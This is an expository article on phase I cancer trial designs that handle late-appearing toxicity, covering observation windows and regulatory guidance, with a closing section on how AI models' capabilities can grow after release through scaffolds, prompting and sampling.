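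Yuan, Lin and colleagues (2018), in *Time-to-event Bayesian Optimal Interval Design to Accelerate Phase I Trials*, extended BOIN to patients whose outcomes are still pending. Their design, TITE-BOIN, predicts the missing outcomes from the follow-up so far and converts the result into a table. Like the rolling six, it doesn't require calculating a dose-toxicity curve during the trial. The rows below are from the table for a 20% target and cohorts of three, as reproduced by Ananthakrishnan, Lin and colleagues (2022) in *An overview of the BOIN design and its current extensions*.

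| Patients treated at this dose | DLTs | Results pending | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 0 or 1 | Raise the dose |
| 3 | 0 | 2 or more | Suspend accrual |
| 3 | 1 | 2 or fewer | Lower the dose |
| 6 | 0 | 3 or fewer | Raise the dose |
| 6 | 0 | 4 or more | Suspend accrual |
| 6 | 1 | 3 or fewer | Same dose |
| 6 | 1 | 4 or more | Suspend accrual |
| 6 | 2 | 4 or fewer | Lower the dose |
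| 9 | 1 | 2 or fewer | Raise the dose |
| 9 | 1 | 3 | Raise the dose if the pending patients have enough follow-up; otherwise same dose |

The trial suspends accrual when more than half of the results at a dose are pending, unless the DLTs so far already call for a lower dose. With three patients treated and no DLTs, the dose can go up while one result is pending, but the trial waits if two or more are. A single DLT in the first three patients is enough to lower the dose immediately, even if the other two have only just started treatment. A 3+3 design would instead give three more patients the same dose.

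For the last row, the investigators add up the pending patients' follow-up and divide it by the length of the window. They raise the dose if the result is at least 0.77. Three patients who have each completed a little over three weeks of a 12-week window meet this requirement. If toxicity usually began in the third month, their follow-up would provide almost no evidence that the dose is safe. TITE-BOIN therefore shares the weakness of uniform weights, although the limit on pending results makes it less dangerous.

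The table also permits a risky step after six patients. If the first three have finished without a DLT, the dose can go up even if the other three started that day. Chen, Chen and Zhang (2025), working with two of TITE-BOIN's creators, found that protocols varied widely in how they guarded against this. Some required complete results from at least two-thirds of the patients, while others had no minimum.

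They recommend suspending accrual if fewer than 51% of patients at the current dose have complete results. They also recommend waiting if the table indicates escalation but any pending patient has completed less than a quarter of the window. With six patients, the original rule allows escalation when three have complete results, while the 51% rule requires four. In their evaluations, TITE-BOIN with these rules was about as safe and accurate as a design that waits for every result, and the trials were substantially shorter. They advise investigators to recalibrate the rules for each trial, which seems especially important when toxicity is likely to start in the last quarter of the window.

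*Sitravatinib in combination with nivolumab plus ipilimumab* reports a kidney cancer trial that used TITE-BOIN and combined a targeted drug with two immunotherapies. The trial had a nine-week observation window, a target toxicity rate of 30%, a first cohort of three patients and a planned size of about 27.

A time-to-event design is unnecessary if the protocol always waits for complete results. In their decision tree, Tang and colleagues recommend one if the next dose can open before the observation window closes. If the protocol does not specify this, they recommend one when the window is at least four times the interval between patients. TITE-BOIN was the reference answer for only 24 of their 617 trials. Its selection does not show that it is better than TITE-CRM, because the tree puts both in the same class and one of TITE-BOIN's creators is a co-author.

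### Eight designs compared

People who invent a design usually also run the simulations that show its advantages. Barnett and colleagues, a group from three universities, the drug company Bayer and the consultancy ClinBAY, instead compared eight existing designs under the same conditions. They did make some changes of their own, including a version of TITE-CRM that uses the actual drug doses and a curve with two adjustable parameters.

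Barnett and colleagues based their simulations on a trial of a radioactive antibody. Each simulated trial had six doses and at most 30 patients, in cohorts of three. Patients could have up to three six-week cycles, and a new cohort entered after every cycle. The target was a 39.1% risk of toxicity over all three cycles, equivalent to 30% in the first. They ran 5,000 simulations for each design in each scenario.

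Besides the two versions of TITE-CRM, they tested three designs that model toxicity cycle by cycle. The interval-censored design estimates the risk of a DLT in each cycle among patients who have not yet had one. The proportional-odds design also uses lower-grade toxicity, and the toxicity-profile design combines the grade and type of each side effect into a score. The other three were TITE-BOIN and two versions of mTPI2, a related method that also uses tables.

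The most direct test of patient protection was a scenario in which all six doses were too toxic. The right decision was to stop the trial without recommending a dose, and every patient treated before the trial stopped received an unsafe dose. The table shows the results with the usual safety and stopping rules. The last column is an average over four scenarios.

| Design | Correctly stopped when every dose was unsafe | Average number of patients treated in those trials | Average trial length over four scenarios |
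|---|---|---|---|
| TITE-CRM, one-parameter curve | 63% | 11 | 45 weeks |
| TITE-CRM, two-parameter curve | 73% | 8 | 39 weeks |
| Interval-censored | 29% | 14 | 46 weeks |
| Proportional-odds | 50% | 14 | 41 weeks |
| Toxicity-profile | 72% | 8 | 29 weeks |
| TITE-BOIN | 48% | 13 | 38 weeks |
| TITE-mTPI2 | 51% | 10 | 57 weeks |
| Rolling mTPI2 | 53% | 9 | 63 weeks |

The two-parameter TITE-CRM was among the safest designs here, and it also chose the MTD well across the wider set of 17 scenarios. The toxicity-profile design was equally protective and faster, but it often stopped too soon and missed the MTD when that was one of the higher doses. Barnett and colleagues judged the interval-censored design best overall at choosing the MTD, despite its poor performance when no dose was safe. Their prior assumptions included imaginary patients who made the lowest dose look safer than it was. They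 also generated toxicity in a way that matched the interval-censored design's assumptions more closely than those of the two-parameter TITE-CRM.

No design was best at choosing the MTD in every scenario. With few stopping rules, the two-parameter TITE-CRM chose correctly in 87% of trials when the lowest dose was the MTD. When the fourth dose was the MTD, the proportional-odds design chose correctly in 62% of trials, the interval-censored design in 47%, and every other design in less than 30%. In another scenario, the first-cycle risk of toxicity jumped from 5% at the third dose to 80% at the fourth. The table-based designs chose correctly in 83 to 93% of those trials because they do not fit a smooth curve to such a jump.

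In that scenario, most designs initially gave the third and fourth doses to similar numbers of patients, although the fourth was extremely toxic. A simple safety rule greatly reduced the number on the fourth dose by excluding a dose, and all higher ones, if three out of three patients, four out of six or five out of nine had DLTs in the first cycle. But the full set of stopping rules could be too cautious. When the lowest dose was the MTD, they made the two-parameter TITE-CRM stop half of its trials because that dose seemed unsafe.

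TITE-BOIN's results depend partly on how Barnett and colleagues tuned it. To find the MTD more often, they set it to raise the dose when the DLT rate was 35% or lower, rather than about 31% or lower, as is usual. With the original settings, the table-based designs gave unsafe doses to fewer patients but were much worse at finding an MTD among the higher doses.

The comparison also provides limited evidence about late toxicity, because 30 of every 39 DLTs at the target dose occurred in the first of the three cycles. Accrual was also slow, at three new patients every six weeks, compared with about three a month in the oesophageal cancer trial that Liu and colleagues describe. The results support the two-parameter TITE-CRM when most toxicity is early and accrual is moderate, but they do not show that it would be safe without a pause if patients arrived every few days and most DLTs came near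 the end of the window.

### Do adaptive weights solve the problem?

In a February 2026 preprint, Ameyor and colleagues report a large improvement in safety without suspending accrual. Their method, AW-TITE, replaces TITE-CRM's uniform weights with weights that depend on the DLTs observed so far. They simulated 2,000 trials in each of three scenarios, with 30 patients per trial arriving two weeks apart, a 12-week observation window and a target DLT rate of 25%.

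On average, AW-TITE gave 20.2% of patients a dose above the MTD, compared with 34.0% for TITE-CRM. In a trial of 30 patients, that is about four fewer people given too high a dose. The two designs were about equally accurate. Averaged over the three scenarios, AW-TITE chose the correct dose 55.2% of the time and TITE-CRM 53.0%, although the text of the preprint gives 55.2% for both.

The formula behind these results has a serious flaw. AW-TITE sets a pending patient's weight to the probability that the patient will still have a DLT, which falls as the patient remains well and reaches zero at the end of the window. But the formula uses this weight as the amount of evidence that the dose is safe. A patient who has just started therefore counts more than one who is almost finished, and a patient who finishes without a DLT does not count at all.

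TITE-CRM gives full weight to patients who finish observation without a DLT, as the protocol in *Phase I trial of WEE1 inhibition with chemotherapy and radiotherapy* specifies for a head and neck cancer trial. AW-TITE's formula gives them zero weight, and the preprint wrongly says TITE-CRM does too. If one of six patients had a DLT and the other five finished safely, the formula would keep only the DLT, and the most likely risk based on these six patients alone would be 100%.

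Over a whole trial, the error would make the recommendations much less accurate. If seven patients had DLTs at the third dose and everyone else finished safely, the formula, with the preprint's starting guesses and prior, would put the risk at more than 70% even for the lowest dose, so it would recommend that dose. But the lowest dose was never the right one, and AW-TITE reportedly chose the right dose in more than half of the trials, so the program that produced the results probably did not follow the printed formula. Readers cannot tell from the preprint which method achieved the 20.2%.

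The simulated conditions also favoured AW-TITE. Ameyor and colleagues drew the times to toxicity from a Weibull distribution, a standard family of curves for the time until an event, with the risk rising over the window. AW-TITE assumes the same family and, in the main comparison, the correct shape. They also tested incorrect shapes, but only from the same family and always with rising risk. They acknowledge that a drug that causes one group of toxicities early and another late might need a different model. This pattern is plausible in trials that combine chemotherapy with immunotherapy.

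The accrual results are also hard to reconcile with the explanation that AW-TITE handles pending patients better. When patients arrive weekly, about eleven are pending at a time, and the proportion above the MTD was 14.8 percentage points lower with AW-TITE than with TITE-CRM. When they arrive every four weeks, only about two are pending, but the difference was 13.9 points. If the benefit came from handling pending patients better, it should have shrunk much more.

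The reduction in overdosing was also less important than it sounds. About half of it came from a scenario in which the MTD had a 25% risk and the only higher dose had a 30% risk. Across the three scenarios, AW-TITE prevented about 0.8 DLTs per trial. Ordinary BOIN gave even fewer patients a dose above the MTD (14.8% on average), but it chose the right dose in only 49.6% of trials. Ameyor and colleagues call their method ready for use, but it first needs a corrected formula and a test with other patterns of toxicity.

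### Delayed benefit, drug pairs and shared information

Newer designs must often choose a dose that is both effective and tolerable. A higher dose of an immunotherapy may increase harm without increasing benefit, so the MTD may not be the most useful dose. If a tumour takes months to shrink, investigators must wait to learn about both toxicity and benefit in the same patient. A design that considered only early outcomes could reject an effective dose before tumours had time to shrink and continue with one that causes late toxicity.

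*Joint TITE-CRM for Dual Agent Dose Finding Studies* (Barnett, Boix and colleagues, 2025) addresses this problem for pairs of drugs. Investigators can normally assume that a higher dose of a single drug is at least as toxic as a lower one, but when they combine two drugs, they may not know whether more of drug A and less of drug B raises or lowers the total risk. One of the paper's two designs compares several plausible rankings of the dose combinations by toxicity, and the other models the two drugs' actual doses and their interaction.

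Both designs give partial weights to pending results for toxicity and for signs of activity against the cancer. If a patient has a DLT before the tumour responds, follow-up for benefit stops. A combination qualifies only if it is sufficiently likely to be both safe and active, and the design then balances expected benefit against expected harm. Both designs outperformed a table-based competitor derived from TITE-BOIN in simulations, but the designs' inventors ran those simulations.

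*Shared Keyboard* (Zhao, Shi and Xu, 2026) tries to correct a weakness of table-based designs, which base each decision mainly on patients at the current dose. It also uses results from neighbouring doses, giving more weight to the next higher dose than to the next lower one. In one simulated trial with a 30% target, two of nine patients on the third dose had a dose-limiting toxicity, as did two of three on the fourth. The ordinary Keyboard design uses only the 22% rate at the third dose and would escalate again. *Shared Keyboard* borrows from the other doses, uses a rate of about 30%, and keeps the next cohort at the third dose.

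Zhao and his co-authors have extended this method to pending outcomes too. Sharing information between doses could stop investigators from returning to a dose that has already harmed patients, but the method can only use toxicity that has already appeared. If no patient at any dose has reached the weeks when harm begins, the neighbouring doses will look safe as well.

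## How long should the observation window be?

TITE-CRM and similar designs let investigators use a longer window without pausing enrollment, but they still have to choose its length. A longer window captures more toxicity, but it also means that more patients are still under observation at each dosing decision and more leave the trial early because their disease progresses. It also makes the effects of the drug harder to separate from those of the illness.

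### The cost of a longer window

The table compares three windows for a drug with the toxicity pattern that Altzerinakou and colleagues found, where about a quarter of patients have a severe toxicity in the first cycle and about half have one within six cycles. It assumes four-week cycles, an even risk across cycles 2 to 6, and one new patient a week. It also assumes that a fifth of the remaining patients leave the trial each cycle because their cancer has progressed.

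| Window | Share of six-cycle toxicity that falls within it | Patients pending at each arrival, if none has left or had a DLT | Patients who stay to the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 weeks | 48% | 3 | 80% |
| 12 weeks | 72% | 11 | 51% |
| 24 weeks | 100% | 23 | 26% |

Extending the window from 4 weeks to 12 captures another quarter of the toxicity, but almost half of the patients leave before the window closes. With a 24-week window, only about eight of 30 patients would stay to the end, and they might not be typical of the rest.

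Investigators can avoid some of this loss by continuing to record toxicity after the cancer progresses. De Haan, van Werkhoven and colleagues (2019), in *Study protocols of three parallel phase 1 trials combining radical radiotherapy*, describe trials of olaparib in lung, breast, and head and neck cancer. In these trials, investigators complete the toxicity assessments for the first year after treatment even if the patient's cancer progresses during that year. But by then the patient may be taking another drug with its own side effects.

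A longer window also gives the illness more time to cause symptoms that look like toxicity. Suppose the illness alone causes an apparent DLT in 3% of patients in each cycle. Over six cycles, about 17% of patients would have at least one. With a target of 20%, even a harmless drug would seem to be near its MTD at every dose.

Investigators can allow for this if they know the background rate. Van Werkhoven and colleagues recommend estimating it from patients who had the same radiotherapy without the new drug. The starting guess for the toxicity rate at any dose should then be no lower than that. In the olaparib trials, the investigators aimed to define DLTs so that standard treatment alone would cause them in no more than 10% of patients, and they set the target at 15%. That leaves about five percentage points for olaparib. Each arm was to have at most 36 patients, so five points is about two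 patients, a difference that could easily arise by chance.

A control group would give a direct measure of the background rate. Saad, Coart and colleagues (2023), in *Trial Design for Cancer Immunotherapy*, favour randomised trials early in a drug's development, mainly to judge whether the drug works. The same comparison would help with toxicity, but in a trial of two or three dozen patients, every patient in a control group means one fewer at the doses under test.

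### Why the target rate must change too

A longer window can lower the MTD if the target DLT rate stays the same, as in the earlier example of three doses. If severe toxicity follows the pattern in the table, a dose that causes DLTs in 20% of patients in the first cycle will cause them in about 43% over six cycles. Keeping the rate to 20% over six cycles would require a dose that causes DLTs in only about 8% of patients in the first cycle, which may be too low to treat the cancer.

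Investigators can avoid this by converting the target to suit the longer window, as Barnett and colleagues did in their comparison of eight designs.

The converted target is reliable only if the assumed timing of DLTs is accurate. If a drug caused all its DLTs in the first cycle, a 43% target over six cycles would permit a dose that harmed 43% of patients within four weeks. A separate limit on first-cycle DLTs would prevent this. If the drug caused more late toxicity than expected, the total would exceed 43% and the investigators would lower the dose. With a one-cycle window, they would have had no reason to lower it.

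Converting the target keeps the expected dose the same, but that dose may still be unacceptable. A 43% risk of severe toxicity over half a year might be reasonable for a patient with no other treatment but too high for someone who could take the drug for years. In the second case, the investigators should deliberately choose a lower target and accept the resulting lower dose.

### What 141 trials chose

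The best evidence on current practice is the 2024 review by Yin and colleagues, who searched for published trials that used any of six designs for pending or late outcomes. They found 141 up to March 2023, all but three of them in cancer. The rolling six accounted for 76 and TITE-CRM for 61, including three that used a version that uses information on treatment cycles. Only one of the remaining four used TITE-BOIN. The number of such trials published each year had been growing by less than one trial a year.

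The TITE-CRM trials had a median window of 12 weeks (range 3 to 104). That is not typical of phase I trials as a whole, because the review included only trials with designs that handle incomplete results, and investigators who expect late toxicity have a reason to choose TITE-CRM. The populations also differed, since 57 of the 61 TITE-CRM trials enrolled only adults, while many of the rolling six trials enrolled children.

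The paper gives two figures for the share of TITE-CRM trials with a window longer than the first cycle. The abstract has 52.5%, which would be 32 trials, and the main text has 70.5%, or 43 trials. Both give 6.6% for the rolling six. The paper doesn't explain the difference, and the median of 12 weeks is compatible with either figure. The main text also has an error elsewhere, giving 19 of 76 rolling six trials as 34.5% instead of 25%. On either figure, more than half of the TITE-CRM trials had a window longer than the first cycle, compared with about one in fifteen rolling six trials.

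According to van Werkhoven and colleagues, the choice of window depends on the clinicians' experience with the treatments and on published results in the same disease. But poor reporting makes it difficult to learn from earlier trials' choices. Only five of the 61 TITE-CRM trials reported enough for someone else to repeat the final analysis, and most did not report when their DLTs occurred, which is what the next team to study a similar treatment most needs to know to choose a window.

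Yin and colleagues probably missed some trials because their review relied mainly on one database and its citation links. One author extracted all the data, and two others checked only 18 of the 141 publications.

### Different windows for different toxicities

A trial can use different windows for different side effects. The kidney cancer trial in *Sitravatinib in combination with nivolumab plus ipilimumab* used a nine-week window for immune reactions, because the two immunotherapies were known to cause late ones, and a three-week window for other side effects. The shorter window suits side effects that appear early and gives the illness less time to cause symptoms that could be mistaken for side effects.

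Six of the first seven patients had immune reactions, but only one of these was a DLT, a severe inflammation of the muscles. Three other patients had reactions within the nine-week window, but these did not count as DLTs because they were moderate or subsided within three weeks of treatment with drugs such as steroids. The remaining two had severe reactions after the window had closed.

Six of the seven patients were evaluable, so the DLT rate was 17%, well below the 30% target. The investigators could have raised the dose based on that rate alone, but they judged the combination too toxic, noting that less experienced hospitals would struggle to manage such reactions. They reduced the dose of one immunotherapy, ipilimumab, by 30%. This allowed them to raise sitravatinib to the highest planned dose, at which three of nine patients had a DLT.

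A longer window would not necessarily have changed the DLT count. One of the two patients with late reactions had severe muscle and joint pain, but steroids relieved it within three days, so it would not have counted as a DLT whenever it occurred. About 16 weeks later the same patient died of acute hepatitis. The investigators considered the trial treatment a possible cause, but also atovaquone, a drug the patient was taking to prevent infection. A liver biopsy did not show the usual pattern of immunotherapy damage. Even if the window had included this death, the investigators would still have had to decide whether the trial drugs caused it.

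The olaparib trials also separate early from late toxicity, with a different list of DLTs for each period. In the lung trial, for example, a severe skin reaction counts as an early DLT if it is still present nine weeks after treatment, and a severe narrowing of the oesophagus counts as a late DLT. The early period ends three months after treatment, and the late period ends a year after treatment. The lung trial began as a 3+3, but the investigators switched to TITE-CRM to include late toxicity.

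De Haan and colleagues cite two earlier trials to show how much the window can matter. In one, which combined the related drug veliparib with radiotherapy to the chest wall, the MTD based on early toxicity was 200 mg twice a day. After late toxicity appeared, the investigators reduced it to 50 mg. In the other, which combined olaparib with radiotherapy and an antibody, the MTD based on early toxicity was 50 mg twice a day. Severe late toxicity appeared six months after treatment, and the investigators recommended 25 mg.

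The veliparib result also casts doubt on whether a year is long enough. The late toxicity in that trial did not begin until a year after treatment ended, just as the window in the olaparib trials would be closing. De Haan and colleagues chose a year because it covers most late damage to the oesophagus and most lung inflammation. Their protocols continue follow-up for two years in the breast trial and five in the lung trial, so the investigators may well see slower damage, but it would not be included in the model used to choose a dose.

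Sometimes the window has to change because the treatment does. Yin and colleagues describe a trial in children that tested infusions of donor immune cells, together with the drug methotrexate, after a transplant. When the investigators extended the methotrexate treatment, they lengthened the window from 100 to 180 days. This was sensible, since a window that ends long before treatment does will miss cumulative harm. But a patient who was well at 100 days could still have had a toxic reaction by day 180, so patients from before and after the change are comparable only if the investigators apply the longer window to both groups.

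### A short window with a later review

Paoletti, Le Tourneau and colleagues (2014), in *Defining dose-limiting toxicity for phase 1 trials of molecularly targeted agents*, surveyed people who had written phase I trial reports. Of the 400 people contacted, 65 completed the questionnaire, and 87% of those favoured extending the window beyond the first cycle if this did not delay enrolment. This evidence is limited because the response rate was low and people worried about late toxicity may have been more likely to answer.

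The survey also produced a compromise in which investigators would keep making decisions during the trial as patients arrive, then reanalyse all the safety data at the end before recommending a dose for phase II. For checkpoint inhibitors, whose immune reactions mostly begin after the first cycle, Saad and colleagues suggest much the same if a longer window is not feasible.

The final review protects patients in the next trial better than those in the current one. By the time it takes place, some patients may have taken doses that the investigators would have avoided had they known about the late toxicity. The review can also include only toxicity that was recorded, so patients must be followed for as long as they would be with a longer window, although dose escalation doesn't have to wait for that follow-up.

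Another compromise is to keep the short window but count a later toxicity as a DLT if it seems to be delayed or cumulative. Yin and colleagues cite a trial of the checkpoint inhibitor camrelizumab that did this. It could make a large difference for some drugs. In a reanalysis of trials of bortezomib, a drug for blood cancers, 54% of DLTs came after the first cycle. But a DLT rate calculated this way is hard to interpret. Late DLTs count against the dose, while patients who left after one cycle still count as safe, so the rate does not correspond to any definite window and has no obvious target for comparison.

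More than 90% of the survey's respondents also wanted to count a dose reduction as a DLT if the patient received only 70% of the planned dose. Counting these reductions could make a short window more informative, because trouble taking the full dose in the first month may be a sign that a patient will not tolerate months of treatment.

### What regulators ask for

The European Medicines Agency treats the two main classes of cancer drug differently. For chemotherapy, its *Guideline on the clinical evaluation of anticancer medicinal products* (2023) keeps the traditional aim of finding the dose-limiting toxicities and the maximum tolerated dose, which it calls "generally straightforward". It also says that patients who tolerate the drug should preferably receive at least two cycles at the same dose.

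For other cancer drugs, the guideline warns that DLTs may first occur after several cycles and that investigators may need to define both the DLT and the MTD differently. Its example is nerve damage from drugs like bortezomib, which often appears after the first cycle. The guideline says investigators should use laboratory and animal results, and any data from healthy volunteers, to work out an "appropriate safety observation time". It is reasonable to base the window on the drug, but animal results can be a poor guide, as they were for fialuridine.

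This version is the sixth revision and is still in force, according to the agency's page on *Evaluation of anticancer medicinal products*. The agency is preparing a replacement and consulted on a *Concept paper on the revision of the guideline* (2025) between April and July 2025.

In the United States, the FDA has concentrated on how companies choose a dose. Through Project Optimus, it encourages them to look for the dose with the best balance of benefit and harm instead of the highest tolerable one, as Mukherjee, Moscovici and Liu (2025) explain in *Estimands for Early Phase Dose Optimization Trials in Oncology*. In its final guidance on optimising the dosage of cancer drugs, issued in August 2024, the FDA recommends that companies compare several dosages, preferably in a randomised trial, before applying for approval. It also asks them to consider milder side effects.

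A randomised comparison makes the first window less critical, because more patients take each dose and investigators can follow them for longer. Even so, a trial with 40 patients on each of two doses, and true six-month rates of severe toxicity of 20% and 40%, would have only about an even chance of finding a statistically significant difference.

The FDA asks for longer follow-up after gene therapy than any dose-escalation trial could wait for. Its 2020 guidance, *Long Term Follow-Up After Administration of Human Gene Therapy Products*, recommends 15 years for treatments that use certain viruses to insert genes into the patient's DNA, and up to 15 years for gene editing. For adeno-associated viruses, which rarely insert their genes, it recommends up to five years. Doctors examine patients at least once a year for the first five years. After that, yearly contact by telephone or questionnaire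 can be enough.

New patients can start treatment years before the first ones complete these follow-up periods, so the periods are not observation windows in the sense used for choosing a dose. But the cases already described justify their length. Five years of follow-up would have missed both the last leukaemia in the early trial for immune deficiency and the last blood cancer among the boys treated with Skysona. In November 2023 the FDA went further for CAR-T therapy and advised lifelong monitoring for new cancers.

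### When no window is long enough

An observation window can miss a harm because the harm appears too late or because it is too rare to show up in a small trial. Lengthening the window helps only with the first problem. If n patients are all observed long enough for a particular harm to appear and none of them has it, the true risk could still be as high as about 3/n, using the usual 95% confidence limit. That is 10% for 30 patients, 1% for 300, and 0.1% for 3,000.

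Later trials provide more patients and more time. Under the 1994 international guideline ICH E1, companies developing a drug for long-term use in non-life-threatening diseases should normally treat about 1,500 people in total, 300 to 600 of them for six months and at least 100 for a year. If none of those 100 has a particular serious reaction, the one-year risk of that reaction is probably below 3%. A reaction that takes a year to appear and affects one patient in 50 could therefore go unseen until after approval. Regulators often approve cancer drugs that have been tested on fewer patients, because they accept more uncertainty when the disease is likely to be fatal.

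*Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics* (Downing, Shah and colleagues, 2017) measured how often new safety problems emerged after approval for 222 drugs and biological products that the FDA approved between 2001 and 2010. The median follow-up was 11.7 years. Seventy-one of the products (32%) had at least one safety event. The events were three withdrawals, 61 new boxed warnings (the FDA's most prominent kind) and 59 public safety communications. The median time from approval to a product's first event was 4.2 years. Events were about twice as frequent for products with accelerated approval, which the FDA often grants to cancer drugs on the basis of early evidence.

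The 4.2 years reflects rarity and slow detection as well as late onset, so it is not a time to toxicity. A reaction that starts within an hour of the first dose can take years to identify if it affects one patient in 50,000. The study therefore cannot show how many of the problems a longer phase I window would have revealed, though such a window would almost certainly have revealed none of the rare ones.

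Much of the monitoring after approval depends on doctors and patients reporting suspected reactions. Hazell and Shakir reviewed 37 studies in *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions* (2006) and found that a median of 94% of reactions went unreported. At that rate, if 10,000 people took a drug and ten of them had a particular reaction, regulators would receive fewer than one report on average. Late reactions are probably even less likely to be reported, since doctors often don't connect them with a treatment that ended months earlier.

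Companies can also study lower doses after approval, but Josephson (2023) notes that they do not usually commit to this in the European Union. Doctors have sometimes lowered the dose themselves. Regulators have accepted lower doses of bortezomib and the chemotherapy drug capecitabine in trials of newer drugs because these doses were already in general use. For some other drugs, doctors have adopted a lower dose, but the evidence has been too weak for regulators to approve it.

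## How much can an AI model's capabilities grow after release?

AI developers also test a language model for a limited time before many people use it. The model is a program that uses billions of numbers, called weights, to turn its input into text. Training sets the weights, and a given version normally keeps them after release, just as a drug keeps the same molecule after approval. But what people can do with the model also depends on the software around it, the instructions they give it and the money they spend on running it. They can change all of these later, so a model may turn out to be more capable than it seemed in the developer's tests.

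### More capability from the same weights

A language model by itself can only produce output. To let it act, programmers build a scaffold, or harness, which is software that repeatedly passes the model's output to tools and returns the results to the model until the task is finished. *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes the scaffold that Epoch AI, a research organisation, uses to test models on unsolved mathematics problems. The model can run commands, edit files, keep notes in a lasting memory, delegate parts of the work to subordinate agents and check how much time and money it has left. It also has algebra software, a proof checker and an offline library of 476,000 mathematics papers. With these tools the model can test an idea, find a mistake and try again, which it cannot do in a single reply.

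Users can sometimes improve a model's capabilities just by changing the prompt, the text they give it. They can include a few solved examples or ask the model to work through a problem step by step.

Users can also ask for many answers and choose one. If a model solves a problem in 10% of attempts, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 20 is right is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. Real attempts are less independent than this, because a model tends to repeat the same mistake on a given problem. The user also has to recognise the right answer, which is easy when a computer can check it, as with a formal proof. Otherwise the user has to rely on a vote among the answers, or on another model's judgement, and the most common answer may be wrong.

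Most of these methods need more computing power each time someone uses the model, to allow for longer reasoning, more steps or more attempts.

### The compute-equivalent gain

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, made an early attempt to compare such methods. They sorted them into tools, prompting, scaffolds, ways of choosing among answers, and better data for fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of data. A five-point improvement on one test may be much harder to achieve than on another, so they converted each improvement into the extra training that would have had the same effect. They called this the compute-equivalent gain and calculated it as follows:

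1. Take a model trained with an amount of computing C, and measure its score without the new method.
2. Measure its score with the method.
3. Estimate the amount of computing, C′, needed to train a model that reaches the second score without the method.
4. Divide C′ by C.

For example, developers fine-tuned Toolformer, a small model, to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. It then beat the much larger GPT-3 on tests of factual knowledge and mathematics, although training GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much computing. Fine-tuning therefore helped on these tests as much as using more than 20 times the computing in training would have. It took about 0.1% as much computing as the original training.

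Most of the methods Davidson and colleagues examined had a gain of more than 5, and some more than 20. In its summary of the paper, Epoch AI gives a typical range of 5 to 30 and reports that some methods match 5 to 20 times more training compute for less than 1% of the original training cost. Training GPT-4 took roughly $50 million of computing, so 1% would be about $500,000, which far more people and companies can afford. Running costs varied more. Step-by-step reasoning multiplied them by about 10, and having a second model choose the best of 100 solutions multiplied them by 200.

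A gain of 20 does not make a model as good overall as one trained with 20 times the computing power. More training usually improves a model at many things, whereas giving it a calculator helps only with arithmetic. One kind of fine-tuning had a gain of more than 3,900 at following instructions and none on many other language tasks. Davidson and colleagues relied on published results rather than running experiments, and they had little confidence in any single estimate. The estimates are now mainly of historical interest, because developers have since trained step-by-step reasoning into their models, and prompting a model to reason this way probably adds much less than it did in 2023.

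METR, an organisation that tests what AI models can do on their own, ran experiments in 2024 using 195 tasks, including programming, repairing servers and answering difficult questions. With a simple scaffold, the raw version of GPT-4 succeeded at 5% of the tasks. The June 2023 version, which OpenAI had trained further to follow instructions and use tools, succeeded at 30%. METR then added better tools and prompts, and a second model that picked the best of eight possible actions at every step. This raised the success rate to 38%, but the increase was not statistically significant.

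The rise from 5% to 30% includes training that OpenAI did before it first released GPT-4 in March 2023, so it is not a measure of growth after release. The eight points are closer to what an outside user could have added. METR took them as tentative evidence that a model is hard to improve greatly once its developer has fine-tuned it well, but still expected substantial room for improvement.

METR proposed that developers add a safety margin by assuming a model is more dangerous than their tests indicate, to allow for improvements that they or others might make before the next round of testing. The margin would matter most if someone stole the weights, because the developer could no longer limit what people did with the model. Davidson and colleagues had proposed much the same thing and called it a "safety buffer". Neither group specified how large it should be.

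### Gains that users have made

METR's figure of eight points now looks like an underestimate of what a determined user can add. *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (Land, 2026) describes a system that Land built as an independent researcher in late 2025. ARC-AGI-2 is a set of visual puzzles, each of which shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid, and is allowed two guesses.

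Land's scaffold collects up to 29 answers to each puzzle from GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5. The models get these answers by reading the puzzle as text, looking at it as a picture or writing a program to solve it. GPT-5.2 then reads all the answers and their reasoning in three separate runs, which together select the two guesses. ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, tested the system on puzzles that Land had never seen, and it solved 72.9% of them.

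To measure how much the scaffold added, we need the models' scores without any scaffold. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) gives 31% for Gemini 3 Pro alone. The 54.0% that Land lists for the model was obtained with another scaffold, built by the company Poetiq.

| System | Score on ARC-AGI-2 | Cost per puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro alone | 31% | $0.81 |
| Gemini 3 Pro with Poetiq's scaffold | 54% | $31 |
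| Claude Opus 4.5 alone | 37.6% | $2.40 |
| GPT-5.2 alone | 52.9% | $1.90 |
| Land's system, using all three companies' models | 72.9% | $38.99 |

Land's system scored 20 points higher than the best of its models, at about 20 times the cost. Higher spending alone would not have achieved this. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro cost about eight times as much per puzzle as GPT-5.2 and scored only 54.2%.

Land's results on the public puzzles suggest that most of the improvement came from collecting varied attempts. GPT-5.2 alone solves a little over half of such puzzles, while choosing the most common answer for each of the 167 test grids would have solved about 120. The judges recovered seven more, in which the majority was wrong, and solved another by combining parts of several wrong answers. At least one attempt was right for 144 of the grids, so a better way of choosing could have raised the score further.

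Both Land and Poetiq made these gains without access to the weights. A user can also move a finished scaffold to a newer model. According to The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization*, Poetiq ran its system with GPT-5.2 without adjusting it for that model, and the results improved again. However, Chollet and colleagues note that each scaffold they have seen is specific to one kind of task. Poetiq says that the broader system behind its puzzle solver is for general use, but a gain of 20 points on grid puzzles is weak evidence of how much a user could add to a model's ability in areas such as chemistry or computer hacking.

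Models can now write scaffolds themselves. In *AI4AI at Test-Time*, Qian, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave a stronger model 195 sample questions about what the characters in a story know, believe or want, and asked it to build software that would help a weaker model, GPT-5.4-mini, answer such questions. With the best scaffold, GPT-5.4-mini's average score on the full set of 3,900 questions rose from 49% to 91%, although its weights never changed.

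Much of the improvement came from giving the model less to do. The scaffold sorted questions by type, moved some of the reasoning into ordinary computer code and forced answers into the right format. Fixed rules could solve one of the four sets of questions. It is therefore debatable whether the model itself became more capable, but the combination of model and software did, and that is what people use.

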